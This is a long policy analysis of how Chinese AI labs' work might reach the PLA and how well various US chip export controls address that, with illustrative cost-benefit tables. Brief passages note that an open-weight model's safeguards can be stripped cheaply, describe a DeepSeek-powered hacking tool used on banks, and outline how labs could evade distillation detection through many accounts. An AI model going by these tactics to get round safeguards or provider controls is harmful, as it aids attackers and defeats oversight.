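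The better reply to Huang's argument that the PLA avoids foreign hardware is that the PLA can benefit from American chips without using them. A civilian lab can train a model on Nvidia hardware and publish the weights, and a contractor can then run the model for the PLA on Huawei chips. McFaul and Bresnick point out that many of the models the PLA requests, including DeepSeek's, were trained on American-designed chips. Progress in Chinese hardware weakens this reply, since Zhipu is reportedly training models on Huawei chips. How much the PLA gains from the labs' American chips depends on how much worse the models would be without them and how much a better model helps with the PLA's task.

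### Cyber operations

Hackers can use a better model almost immediately. They work on ordinary computers, and they can usually tell within minutes whether an attack on a test machine has succeeded. A mistake at that stage does no harm. A small team of experts can also start using a new model without waiting for the military to retrain troops or redesign drones.

Chinese models are now good enough to be useful to military hackers. Zhipu's newest open-weight model is about as good as Claude Mythos Preview at building software exploits. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, a user can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. The committee also describes breaches at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to the public reports it cites, the attacker used an open-source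 Chinese tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. Hackers broke into banks long before language models existed, so the case is weak evidence of how much the model added. But it shows that attackers are using such models on real targets, and a military hacking unit could do the same.

The House Homeland Security Committee concludes that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But its example, Zhipu's model, suggests a lag of about five months, which is only slightly shorter. That may still be long enough to protect a good deal of software, if defenders have the stronger model first and use the time to find and fix flaws. If a Chinese lab had been first and shared the model only with the state, Chinese hackers would have had those months to exploit the flaws.

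Codebreaking is similar. In the requests that Probasco and colleagues read, one unit wanted AI to test the strength of several encryption methods, probably including MISTY1, which the Japanese government used until 2013. Since Japan's government no longer uses it, the researchers suggest that the PLA may hope to read old messages it has stored. A lab that found a weakness in a cipher could make such an archive readable within days, and the owners of the messages could do nothing to protect them afterwards.

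### Intelligence analysis

Much intelligence work consists of reading, which language models can do quickly. PLA units have asked for tools to translate Ukrainian documents, transcribe foreign video as it streams and write weekly reports. A general model can do most of this as soon as someone installs it, and an analyst can check a sample of the results.

More ambitious uses require further training. Recorded Future judges that the PLA and the defence industry are concentrating on specialised models, made by training general models further on intelligence material. In a December 2024 patent application, a state-owned defence institute proposed training a model on open sources, agents' reports, intercepted signals, imagery and technical intelligence to support every stage of intelligence work. A better civilian model gives such a project a better starting point, but the PLA gains from each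 release only after repeating the extra training.

PLA researchers have written that current models make up too much information to be used directly on open sources, and that the weaknesses of ChatGPT-like systems in command networks could have catastrophic consequences. Foreign agencies could also plant convincing fakes in the material the models process. A model trained to agree with the Communist Party may give commanders the assessments of Taiwan or American resolve that the party prefers. Recorded Future considers it unclear how far the PLA will use these tools or how well they will work, and warns that companies selling them have reason to exaggerate.

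### Drones and targeting

For drones and targeting, a frontier language model adds much less. Most of the PLA's targeting requests were about finding, locating and tracking things, and a comparatively small vision or sonar model can often do this if it has the right data. The model also has to run on the power the drone or torpedo can spare. Training such a model takes far fewer chips than training a frontier one, so a chip shortage would slow this work less.

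PLA researchers have made larger claims for DeepSeek. Experts at the National University of Defense Technology say it could combine radar, satellite and drone data to help commanders in electronic warfare, according to Cheung and Lau. According to another study, the model is about an eighth the size of GPT-4, small enough for drones. There is some reason to doubt this, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size and the PLA's artillery academy found DeepSeek's R1 too big for small platforms. A frontier model could still help indirectly, by writing code for the engineers who build smaller models.

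The US would try to counter even a large improvement in the PLA's sensing. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026), in a preliminary assessment for the research organisation RAND, treat hiding versus finding as one of four contests that AI could reshape. They suggest that the US military might have to change how it operates to make the most of AI. If the PLA gets better at finding ships, the US Navy can use decoys, move differently or attack the sensors. Lohn has this sort of countermeasure in mind, and the PLA would then need new data to retrain its models.

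### Where a few months would matter

Suppose a Chinese lab reaches a new ability L months before any American lab and shares it only with the PLA. The PLA takes C months to put it to use, and American forces take A months once they have it. The PLA has a working system first only if C is less than L + A. If L is three and the adoption times differ by a year, the military that adopts faster has a working system first, whichever country's lab was ahead. In cyber operations both adoption times may be close to zero, in which case the PLA would be ahead by about L months.

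The same sum explains why good American labs don't guarantee a better-equipped American military, as Probasco and colleagues warn. Chinese labs are usually behind, which makes L negative, but the PLA could still be first if it adopted AI fast enough.

For being first to matter, the benefit must also outlast the lead, because the other side will catch up in a few months. Stolen files are still valuable after that, whereas slightly better delivery schedules help only while the lead lasts. The times below are rough estimates, since nobody has published measurements of how long the PLA takes to put a civilian advance to use.

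| Use | Time to put a new model to work | What remains after the other side catches up | Would a few months' lead matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Days to weeks | Access to networks, stolen data | Yes, a great deal |
| Breaking a cipher | Days to weeks | The contents of intercepted messages | Yes, a great deal |
| Translation and open-source analysis | Weeks | Little | Mostly in a crisis |
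| Deepfakes and propaganda | Weeks to months | The effect on one election or crisis | Sometimes |
| Decision support for commanders | A year or more | Little, outside a war | Rarely |
| Drones, sonar and target recognition | A year or more | Little, outside a war | Hardly |

Unlike a shorter lead, a lead of several years would give the PLA time to build and test weapons that depended on it. Amodei's comparison with medieval swordsmen assumes a gap of three years, so we can't infer much from it about a gap of three months.

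The estimates in the table could also become too long. If AI gets as capable as Amodei expects, it could write the integration software, run simulated tests and train the operators, so more of the armed forces would benefit from a lab's lead before that lead ran out. But AI would still need real recordings to recognise an American submarine, and factories to build the drones.

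## Types of export control and what each assumes about companies

The PLA can benefit from an American chip by using it directly or by using a model that a civilian lab trained on it. Most types of US export control address only direct use. Each type also assumes one of three things about Chinese companies: that any of them might end up supplying the PLA, that officials can identify the ones that do, or that someone can verify a company's promise not to.

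| Control | What it restricts | What it assumes | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country-wide chip limits | Advanced chips for any company with its headquarters in China | Any Chinese buyer's work may reach the military | In force since October 2022, with an opening for Nvidia's H200 |
| Entity List | Nearly all controlled American goods and technology for named organisations | Officials can identify the helpers and will name them | In force; no announced listing of DeepSeek |
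| Military end-user rule | Certain goods for armed forces and those who support them | The exporter can recognise a military buyer | In force |
| Affiliates rule | Exports to companies that listed organisations own by half or more | Help to the military follows ownership | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| H200 licence conditions | What an approved buyer may do with the chips | Somebody can verify the buyer's promise | Washington has approved sales; Democrats in Congress are investigating |
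| Remote-access rule | Chips for data centres that rent a lot of computing to Chinese companies | Data centres know who their customers are | In force since 19 November 2026 |
| Chip location checks | Moving a chip without anyone noticing | A chip's location shows who is using it | Proposed in Congress, which had passed no chip bill by April 2026 |
| Limits on access to American models | Chinese use of closed models | The provider can tell who is behind an account | Mostly set by the AI companies |

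### Country-wide chip limits

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, measures a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly how many trillion operations the chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The main limit has been 4,800 since October 2023.

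Under the original rule of October 2022, whether a chip was banned also depended on how fast it could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which computes as fast as the H100 but has slower connections, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them. BIS dropped the connection test a year after the original rule, which banned the H800, and Nvidia then released the much weaker H20. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the controls as having expanded "in fits and starts" since 2022.

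A country-wide control applies whatever the buyer does, so a video site and a missile institute face the same requirement. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, even if the chips are going to a subsidiary in another country. In its newest chip rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains that large amounts of computing power can train and run models "capable of supporting military- and intelligence-related activities".

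The control assumes only that some products from some Chinese companies will reach the PLA, and that nobody in Washington can say in advance which ones. That is a fairly safe assumption about open releases, given how many PLA units have asked for published models. The control doesn't assume that DeepSeek wants to help the army, and it would work equally well or badly if DeepSeek didn't.

Chinese companies can also design their own chips and have a factory abroad make them. BIS had already told such factories to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. The new rule gives designers in China and some other places fewer ways to rebut that presumption. This control also treats the company as a risk by default.

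The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have gone further, setting up worldwide licensing tiers and controlling the export of some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

### DeepSeek and the Entity List

The Entity List names the Chinese companies that officials consider dangerous and leaves most others alone. A committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and Treasury departments decides which companies to list (齐, 2026, *美国政府暂缓拉黑DeepSeek、长鑫存储等百余家中企*). The Commerce Department normally publishes the listing after the committee agrees.

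Reuters reported in June 2026 that in 2025 the committee had approved listing DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. According to Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, the administration then held back the listings to avoid friction with Beijing. The public case against DeepSeek includes the State Department's allegation that it supported China's military.

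The delay in listing DeepSeek was part of a wider pause. By June 2026 the United States had added nobody to the list since October 2025, which Philip Luck of CSIS called the longest gap in more than a decade. One of Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, had been trying since late 2025 to avoid listing Chinese companies. BIS did not respond to this directly, but said that it used the list and other tools every day. That is hard to reconcile with eight months without an addition. China's foreign ministry objected to the list in general, and experts quoted in Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026) called the delay, if true, "a positive signal".

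There is no public sign that the listing has gone ahead. In November the two governments extended their truce over such measures, so a listing before the new year looks unlikely.

People usually criticise end-user controls because it is hard to tell which companies help the military. US officials believed, rightly or wrongly, that DeepSeek did, and their government still did not act. A list of names is easy to use in trade talks, because each name offends somebody in particular and Washington can add or withhold it with little effort. Country-wide limits can be bargained over too, as the H200 decision showed, but giving one up is more conspicuous than leaving a company off a list.

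Listing DeepSeek would also have less effect than one might expect. As a Chinese company, it already needs a licence to buy advanced American chips. A listing would extend that requirement to ordinary American equipment and software, and would probably end any chance of a licence for H200s. But the list restricts only what a company can receive, so it would not require anyone to stop using DeepSeek's models, and a PLA contractor could still download the next release.

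Zhipu had been on the list for about twenty months when it released the model that rivals Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits. It might have done so sooner if it could buy freely, but it reportedly uses Huawei chips for training, and Washington can't block that part of its supply.

Even when Washington lists a buyer, the chips may still reach it. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reports that listed universities obtained them. An exporter can refuse an order from a listed university, but a Chinese reseller that already owns the chips has much less to fear from American law.

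### Unlisted helpers and the affiliates rule

The military end-user rule is meant to cover buyers that nobody has listed. It requires a licence for certain goods if the exporter knows they are going to armed forces, or to anyone whose work is intended to support military uses. Knowledge includes being aware that this is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the requirement simply by not asking.

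An integrator that sells AI servers to the PLA fits this description well, but a lab whose weights the integrator downloaded does not, because the lab has done nothing specifically for the army. Many cases fall between the two. Zhipu, for example, may have received visitors from a PLA cyber unit, but a seller of network equipment in Texas could not have known. The rule relies on exporters to recognise a relationship that two congressional committees, with access to classified material, could establish only with moderate confidence.

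The affiliates rule uses ownership instead. BIS published it in September 2025 to stop listed organisations from buying through subsidiaries. If listed organisations own 50 percent or more of a company, the same restrictions apply to it without a committee having to approve its listing. BIS suspended the rule that November for a year as part of a trade truce with China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension of the affiliates rule from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, when the rule will return unless the bureau extends the suspension again. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) treats the extension as part of the truce. China's commerce ministry made a matching move, suspending its own controls on 16 American organisations for another two months from 10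 November, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

The rule would not cover DeepSeek, because it applies only to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. SMIC, which is on the Entity List, is one of DeepSeek's new investors, but the entire vehicle through which it invested holds only 17.3 percent. The rule might also miss iFlytek Digital, the leading private winner of the PLA's published AI contracts, because it is a former subsidiary of the listed iFlytek and listed organisations may no longer own half of it. Although ownership is a good guide to who controls a shell company, it is a poor guide to who helps the army, since most of the help on record comes from contractors that were paid for it.

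### Promises attached to H200 licences

Since December 2025 Washington has been willing to let Chinese companies buy the H200, which computes about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. A letter of 12 November 2026 from two senior Democrats in Congress, Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, describes how the sales work. The Senate Finance Committee (2026) published it:

1. A factory in Taiwan makes the chips, and Nvidia sends them to the United States.
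2. The government collects a 25 percent tariff when they arrive.
3. The chips undergo a security review.
4. The Commerce Department grants an export licence, and Nvidia ships the chips to the approved buyer in China.

The January 2026 licensing policy lets officials consider such applications case by case but excludes Nvidia's faster Blackwell chips. An independent US laboratory must confirm what the chips can do. The buyer must show that it won't use the chips for military purposes and that it screens its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

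The physical inspection therefore takes place in America, before export. It can confirm that a box contains H200s and not something faster, but it can't show where they will be a year later. For that, the licence depends on the buyer's assurances and any checks in China.

The sales so far give little reason to trust those checks. Wyden and Neal complain of a "profound lack of due diligence", citing a New York Times investigation which found that the department had approved companies with no physical presence at their listed addresses. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* appears to describe the same investigation, and mentions ties to military suppliers under American sanctions. The two Democrats have a political interest in the matter, and a company's absence from its listed address doesn't prove that the PLA got any chips. But if officials don't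 know where a buyer is, they can't visit it to check whether it has kept its promise.

Even an honest buyer could break its promise. A company that has promised to keep its chips from the army can't bind the Chinese state, which may requisition them once it has ordered mobilisation. The certificate records only the company's intentions, which would count for little in a crisis.

### Renting chips abroad

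Until November 2026, a Chinese lab could avoid most of these rules by using chips in another country over the internet. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a lab in Hangzhou that was not allowed to buy them.

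The rule that took effect on 19 November closes much of this gap. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China or certain other countries under American arms embargoes. BIS will decide applications case by case. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommender systems, which choose what an online shop or social network shows people, is exempt.

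The threshold of 12 million TPP equals the combined performance of about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 had a total of about 32 million TPP, so a lab repeating that training run on rented chips would need nearly three times the threshold. A PLA laboratory renting sixteen H100s would reach only 2 percent of it. The threshold therefore suits a rule aimed at labs that train large models, but it does little to stop military units from renting the small amounts of computing power they have asked for.

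A lab that rented 700 chips in each of twenty places would stay below the threshold only if it did not link the sites, because BIS counts data centres that are linked to share work as a single system. The lab could still use the separate sites to run a finished model or try out many small ones, but training one large model requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest, so some operators may well end up with this arrangement.

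The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS thinks present a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are made. But a company's nationality can be hard to establish. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) found that two of Nvidia's customers in California had Chinese owners. A data centre in Singapore might mistake such a customer for an American company because of its address. The rule directs data centres to investigate indirect ownership, so its effectiveness depends on how well they investigate.

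The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal over Jensen Huang and a woman whom press reports described as a Chinese intelligence asset, a description Huang disputes. Huang had stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive that month and has since returned. The woman runs Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore that is suspected of smuggling chips into China. Wyden and Neal cite a report that the Commerce Department suspended an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia contacted the department. In her letter *Cantwell Tells Lutnick* (2026), Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the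 Senate Commerce Committee, argued that America can't keep its lead if the responsible agency "fails to enforce its own controls". A stricter rule won't change much if the same agency doesn't investigate those who break it.

### Checking where a chip is

Some members of Congress want to use features built into chips to help enforce export controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. One method is to send the chip a message that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip from a server in Singapore takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. Someone who had taken the chip to Beijing could not speed up the reply to make it seem closer.

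This would be quite useful against smuggling from Singapore or Malaysia to China, but much less useful for H200s that are in China legally. Ordinary network delays of a millisecond make the estimate uncertain by about 100 kilometres, and a lab and a PLA institute may be in the same district of Beijing. Even an exact location would not show whose work a chip is running, because a lab can run another organisation's work on chips that never leave its building.

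Location checks are still mostly a proposal. In April 2026, when a House committee was about to discuss bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, McFaul and Bresnick noted that this Congress had proposed dozens of such measures and passed none. The main changes since then, the remote-access rule and the longer suspension of the affiliates rule, both came from BIS. According to the summary of the remote-access rule, data centres, chip factories and exporters are asked to investigate their customers. The summary does not mention tracking the chips.

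### Access to American models

A Chinese lab or military unit can also benefit from American computing by using models trained with it. Anthropic had long refused to sell to customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies anywhere that are more than half Chinese-owned. It reasoned that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, whatever their managers wanted. This reasoning applies the third premise of Amodei's argument to customers, and the ban, like the affiliates rule, draws the line at majority ownership.

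The ban relies on Anthropic knowing who its customers are. A user can get around it by opening an account through a reseller, with a foreign payment card and an internet connection that seems to come from another country. A PLA analyst who wants a document translated can more easily download Qwen, so the ban probably does the army very little direct harm. It matters more to labs that want to distil Claude.

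Distillation is hard to stop because it doesn't require many answers from any one account. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to teach R1's reasoning to its smaller models. A lab with a thousand accounts could get that many answers from an American model in a hundred days if each account sent eight questions a day, which is fewer than a busy student sends. Providers can look for accounts that send suspiciously similar questions or share a payment method, and they can hide the model's step-by-step reasoning, which is the most valuable part to copy. But hiding it makes the model less useful to honest customers, and a patient lab can vary its questions.

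The government has left most of this to the companies. American agencies publicly accused several Chinese labs of distillation in September 2026, but the accusations don't require providers to check users' identities. When BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, it also removed the export category the rule had created for model weights. The Commerce Department can still intervene in particular cases, as it did in June when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. But anyone, including the PLA, may download the open weights that American companies publish.

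### Diverting 16 chips, or 1,000

Suppose a Chinese company has a licence for 100,000 H200s and has promised to keep them from the military, and an inspector may visit and check the serial numbers of a random sample. If a PLA laboratory wanted 16 chips, as one such laboratory requested in May 2025, that would be 0.016 percent of the company's chips. If it wanted 1,000, that would be 1 percent.

If the inspector checks a share *f* of the fleet and *k* chips are missing, the chance of discovering that at least one is missing is about 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. For a 95 percent chance of detecting that 1,000 chips are missing from a fleet of 100,000, the inspector needs to check only 0.3 percent of the fleet, or about 300 chips. If 16 are missing, the inspector needs to check 17 percent, or about 17,000 chips.

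Data centres usually install such chips in servers of eight, and whoever diverts them would probably take whole servers. This makes the inspector's work harder, because the gaps are then all in a few places:

| Chips diverted | Share of the fleet | Chips to check, if taken singly | Servers to check, if taken in eights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.016% | About 17,000 (17%) | About 9,700 of 12,500 (78%) |
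| 1,000 | 1% | About 300 (0.3%) | About 300 of 12,500 (2.4%) |

So a modest inspection could detect the larger diversion, but only a nearly complete count would reliably detect the smaller one. This assumes that the company doesn't cheat in other ways, such as reporting the missing chips as broken. If 1 percent of the fleet fails each year, 1,000 chips genuinely break, so the inspector would need to see the broken chips too.

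The larger diversion is also more serious for training. V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which compute about as fast as H200s, so 1,000 H200s could repeat the run in about four months. The result would be far behind the models of late 2026, but the army would have trained it in secret on its own data. Sixteen chips would need about twenty years, but they are enough to run a good model or simulate how an aircraft looks on radar, which is the sort of work the May 2025 request described.

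The company could also leave every chip where it is and give the PLA some computing time on them. An inspector would then find every serial number present and would have to examine what the chips had been computing. Sixteen chips running all year use about 140,000 of the fleet's 876 million chip-hours. The company writes the usage records. If they were complete, an inspector might notice an unfamiliar customer, but a simulation for a weapons institute can look much like one for a car maker.

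### A lawfully trained model in military hands

Now suppose the company is an honest lab that uses all 100,000 chips to train its own model. The inspector counts every chip, reads every record and finds nothing wrong. The lab then publishes the weights, and a contractor downloads them, installs them on Huawei servers and sells the servers to a PLA command centre.

Nobody has broken the promise attached to the licence, because no chip did any military work. The lab doesn't know about the contractor, and the contractor has never used an American chip. The inspector's detection rate makes no difference because there is no diversion to detect. Yet the PLA has the main benefit of all 100,000 chips, not just 16 or 1,000, because it has the model that was produced with them.

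An end-use condition could in principle cover the model as well as the chips. The licence might require the lab to keep its model from military users, but to comply, the lab would have to not publish the weights and screen everyone who used the model online. That promise would be even harder to verify than the one about chips, because anyone inside the company can copy the weights without any hardware going missing.

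The Entity List has the same difficulty unless Washington lists the lab itself, and it would have little reason to list a lab that had done nothing except publish. Only controls that limit how much computing power the lab can buy or rent affect this route. They make the lab's model worse or delay it for all its users, including the PLA.

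## Choosing controls when sharing is uncertain

Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how likely it is that a lab's next unpublished advance would reach the PLA, yet Washington has to decide what to sell in the meantime. A simple model helps to show which of the unknowns matter most for that decision. Let *p* be the chance that a lab's advance reaches the PLA in time to matter, *V* the harm if it does, *r* the share of that harm a control prevents, and *C* the control's cost, measured in the same units as *V*. The control is worth having if

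*p* × *V* × *r* > *C*

Delay counts as prevention here if it gives the other side time to prepare. The model also assumes that a control doesn't change *p*, which is doubtful.

### A country-wide limit or a list of names

Suppose a lab keeps an advance to itself, such as a model that finds software flaws better than any other. The numbers here are illustrative. If *V* is 100, a country-wide limit on chips might prevent 40 percent of the harm and cost 12. A list of named companies might cost only 2 but prevent only 10 percent of the harm, because officials miss some labs and the listed labs find other suppliers.

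| Chance of reaching the PLA (*p*) | Country-wide limit, net benefit | Named list, net benefit | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 0.1 | 4 − 12 = −8 | 1 − 2 = −1 | Neither |
| Middle: 0.25 | 10 − 12 = −2 | 2.5 − 2 = 0.5 | List |
| High: 0.6 | 24 − 12 = 12 | 6 − 2 = 4 | Country-wide limit |

The list prevents more harm than it costs once *p* is above 0.2. The country-wide limit becomes the better choice above one third, which is the difference in cost (10) divided by the difference in harm prevented when *p* is 1 (30). So the list is the best option only when *p* is between 0.2 and one third, a fairly narrow range.

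The flip point depends heavily on *V*. If *V* is 50, the choice flips when *p* is two thirds, and if *V* is below 33, the country-wide limit is never the better choice. Someone who expects AI to dominate military power, as Amodei does, might set *V* at 1,000, which makes the country-wide limit better once *p* exceeds about 3 percent. If the harm is as large as Amodei thinks, he therefore needs to show only a small chance that Chinese labs will share their advances, not that they probably will. But his argument then depends mostly on *V*, and *C* may not stay at 12 if a policy aimed at such high stakes makes a conflict over Taiwan more likely.

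The model doesn't account for how much officials need to know, and they need to know far less for a country-wide limit than for a list. According to CSET, Sam Bresnick, one of the researchers behind its procurement studies, told the Wall Street Journal that there was "a lot of momentum toward the sledgehammer approach because it's easy". That ease helps when the responsible agency is overstretched, but it doesn't make the harm any larger.

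### How much a control prevents

Researchers can study *r* more easily than *p*, because they can count chips and read company accounts. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a research note from December 2026, compares the computing power installed in the United States with all that Chinese companies can use, including what they rent abroad. If Washington stopped smuggling, enforced its rules on remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, Chinese companies would have about half as much computing power in 2027, and the American lead would be twelvefold instead of sixfold.

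If the cost of a given level of quality falls about fourfold a year, as Amodei guesses, a lab with half the compute would reach each level about six months later, or somewhat less if its chip supply was growing. Six months matters far more in cyber operations than for drones or sonar, so a single figure such as 40 percent obscures how much *r* varies among these uses.

The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad is an early test. *Jensen Huang is back, but China's AI chip crunch is far from over* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply roughly 30 percent of the AI compute available to Chinese companies. Tencent's president said that reduced access could lengthen the development of a future model, and Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term target for data centres. These are predictions, made within days of the announcement.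 *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), a Global Times article, cites a CNBC report that tighter chip access and limits on distillation could widen the gap between Chinese and American models through 2027.

Smuggling lowers *r*. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips. Part of their evidence is that the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports shipping there. Smuggling may not explain all of that gap, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it sent them, and the category includes ordinary servers. The prices are stronger evidence, since servers that came through Indonesia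 and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far more than ordinary servers cost.

The effects of listing companies by name have been easier to measure. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares 149 companies on the Entity List with similar unlisted ones, using accounts from 2012 to 2024. Listing reduced revenue by 58 percent, employment by 33 percent and total assets by 36 percent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so listed companies shrank but generally stayed in business. The sample covers only about an eighth of the Chinese companies on the list because the others had too little financial data.

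Losing revenue also doesn't necessarily make a company's models worse. *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist* (Zhang, 2025) reports that when Washington listed Zhipu in January 2025, the company said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business. Zhipu had reason to reassure its customers, but its later success with a model that builds software exploits suggests that the listing did little to prevent the kind of harm that matters here.

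### When the lab publishes its model

The answer changes when *p* differs by route. With open release, *p* is close to 1 whatever the company wants, since the PLA only has to download the file. *V* is smaller, because every other army can download it too. The next table adds open release to the earlier example and sets *p* for an unpublished advance at 0.2. The numbers are again illustrative.

| Route | *p* | *V* | Harm a country-wide limit prevents | Harm a list prevents |
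|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0.95 | 40 | 15.2 (*r* = 0.4) | 0.8 (*r* = 0.02) |
| Unpublished advance | 0.2 | 100 | 8 (*r* = 0.4) | 2 (*r* = 0.1) |
| Both routes | | | 23.2, at a cost of 12 | 2.8, at a cost of 2 |

Export controls on listed companies do almost nothing to keep the PLA from benefiting from openly released models, because it can switch to a model from another lab. A country-wide limit makes those alternatives worse too.

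If it were certain that no Chinese lab would hand over unpublished work, the country-wide limit would still prevent 15.2 units of harm at a cost of 12, but the list would prevent only 0.8 at a cost of 2 and would no longer be worth having. Whether companies would share unpublished work with the state therefore matters much more to the case for a list than to the case for a country-wide limit. The case for a country-wide limit depends more on how much the PLA gains from an openly released model. If that gain is below about 32 units, open release alone doesn't justify the limit.

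McFaul and Bresnick rely mainly on this route. They argue that commercial labs, not the government, train China's most capable models, so slowing the labs will also slow the PLA. They accept that restrictions may be costly for industry but write that inaction risks "far graver consequences". In effect, they claim that *p* × *V* × *r* exceeds *C*. Their procurement documents are good evidence that *p* is high for published models, but they provide much less evidence about *V*.

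*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a paper that models the effects of releasing weights, points out that chip controls may slow future models but can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing one it has already trained. Controls also can't take back models the PLA has already downloaded, so *V* should include only what the next model adds to those.

Washington could instead list the integrators that build published models into military systems, but they may be easy to replace. In *The Private Firms Powering China's Military AI Push* (2026), a Diplomat article reposted by QOSHE, the policy analyst Charles Sun warns that the owner of a small company can respond to a listing by dissolving it and registering the same team under a new name. A ban by the PLA itself offers a rough test of what listing an integrator would achieve. In February 2026, the PLA barred Shanxi 100 Trust, one of its main DeepSeek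 contractors, from all military procurement for a year for falsifying bid documents. Military units apparently kept requesting DeepSeek-based systems that summer.

### Controls may push companies towards the state

Sun also describes an "export control paradox". Companies that struggle to buy Nvidia chips turn to Huawei's, which makes them more dependent on a state that can influence who gets compute. This gives them a reason to seek PLA contracts, which are a visible way to prove they are politically reliable. If this is right, controls raise *p*.

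The best measurements come from *Sanction Busting or Industry Boosting?*, Li's slides on how Beijing responded when the United States listed 270 Chinese companies. In the two years after a listing, the listed companies and their Chinese competitors each gained about 14 more government contracts than similar companies that sanctions had not yet affected. Publicly traded companies on the list also received about $14.4 million each in extra subsidies over three years. The data end in 2023, before most of the growth in Chinese language models. Li counts government contracts in general, so the results show companies moving closer to the state but not necessarily to the military.

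Zhipu's fundraising is weak evidence that Washington's listing of the company pushed it toward state money. Two months after the listing, Zhipu raised more than 1 billion yuan from investors that included state-owned funds in Hangzhou, according to Caixin Global (2025). But DeepSeek, which Washington has not listed, also took state money in 2026, and a Chinese lab that needs billions has few other sources.

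Leaving its cost aside, a control makes things worse only if the feedback raises *p* enough to outweigh the harm the control prevents. With a control in place, the remaining harm is the new *p* times *V* times (1 − *r*). If *p* starts at 0.3 and the country-wide limit prevents 40 percent of the harm, the limit makes things worse only if *p* rises above 0.5. The list prevents only 10 percent, so it makes things worse if *p* rises above about 0.33. A listing is also more likely to change a company's attitude, because it singles the company out and publicly labels it as helping the army. The feedback is therefore a more serious problem for lists than for country-wide limits, although a country-wide limit could change the behaviour of many more companies.

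Controls may also encourage open release. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often programmers copied language-model projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy events, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China and by 0.012 for American ones. This is a correlation, and copying a project is different from publishing a model. If controls lead more labs to publish, *p* will rise and *V* will fall, because foreign armies and defenders will get the models too.

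### Controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking

A common objection to broad controls, which Brookings has published, is that cutting China off from American chips will push it to develop its own more effectively. China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10 percent in 2020 to 41 percent in 2025, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. The experts in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs* (2026) thought the latest restrictions would reduce access in the short term but give Beijing more reason to catch up.

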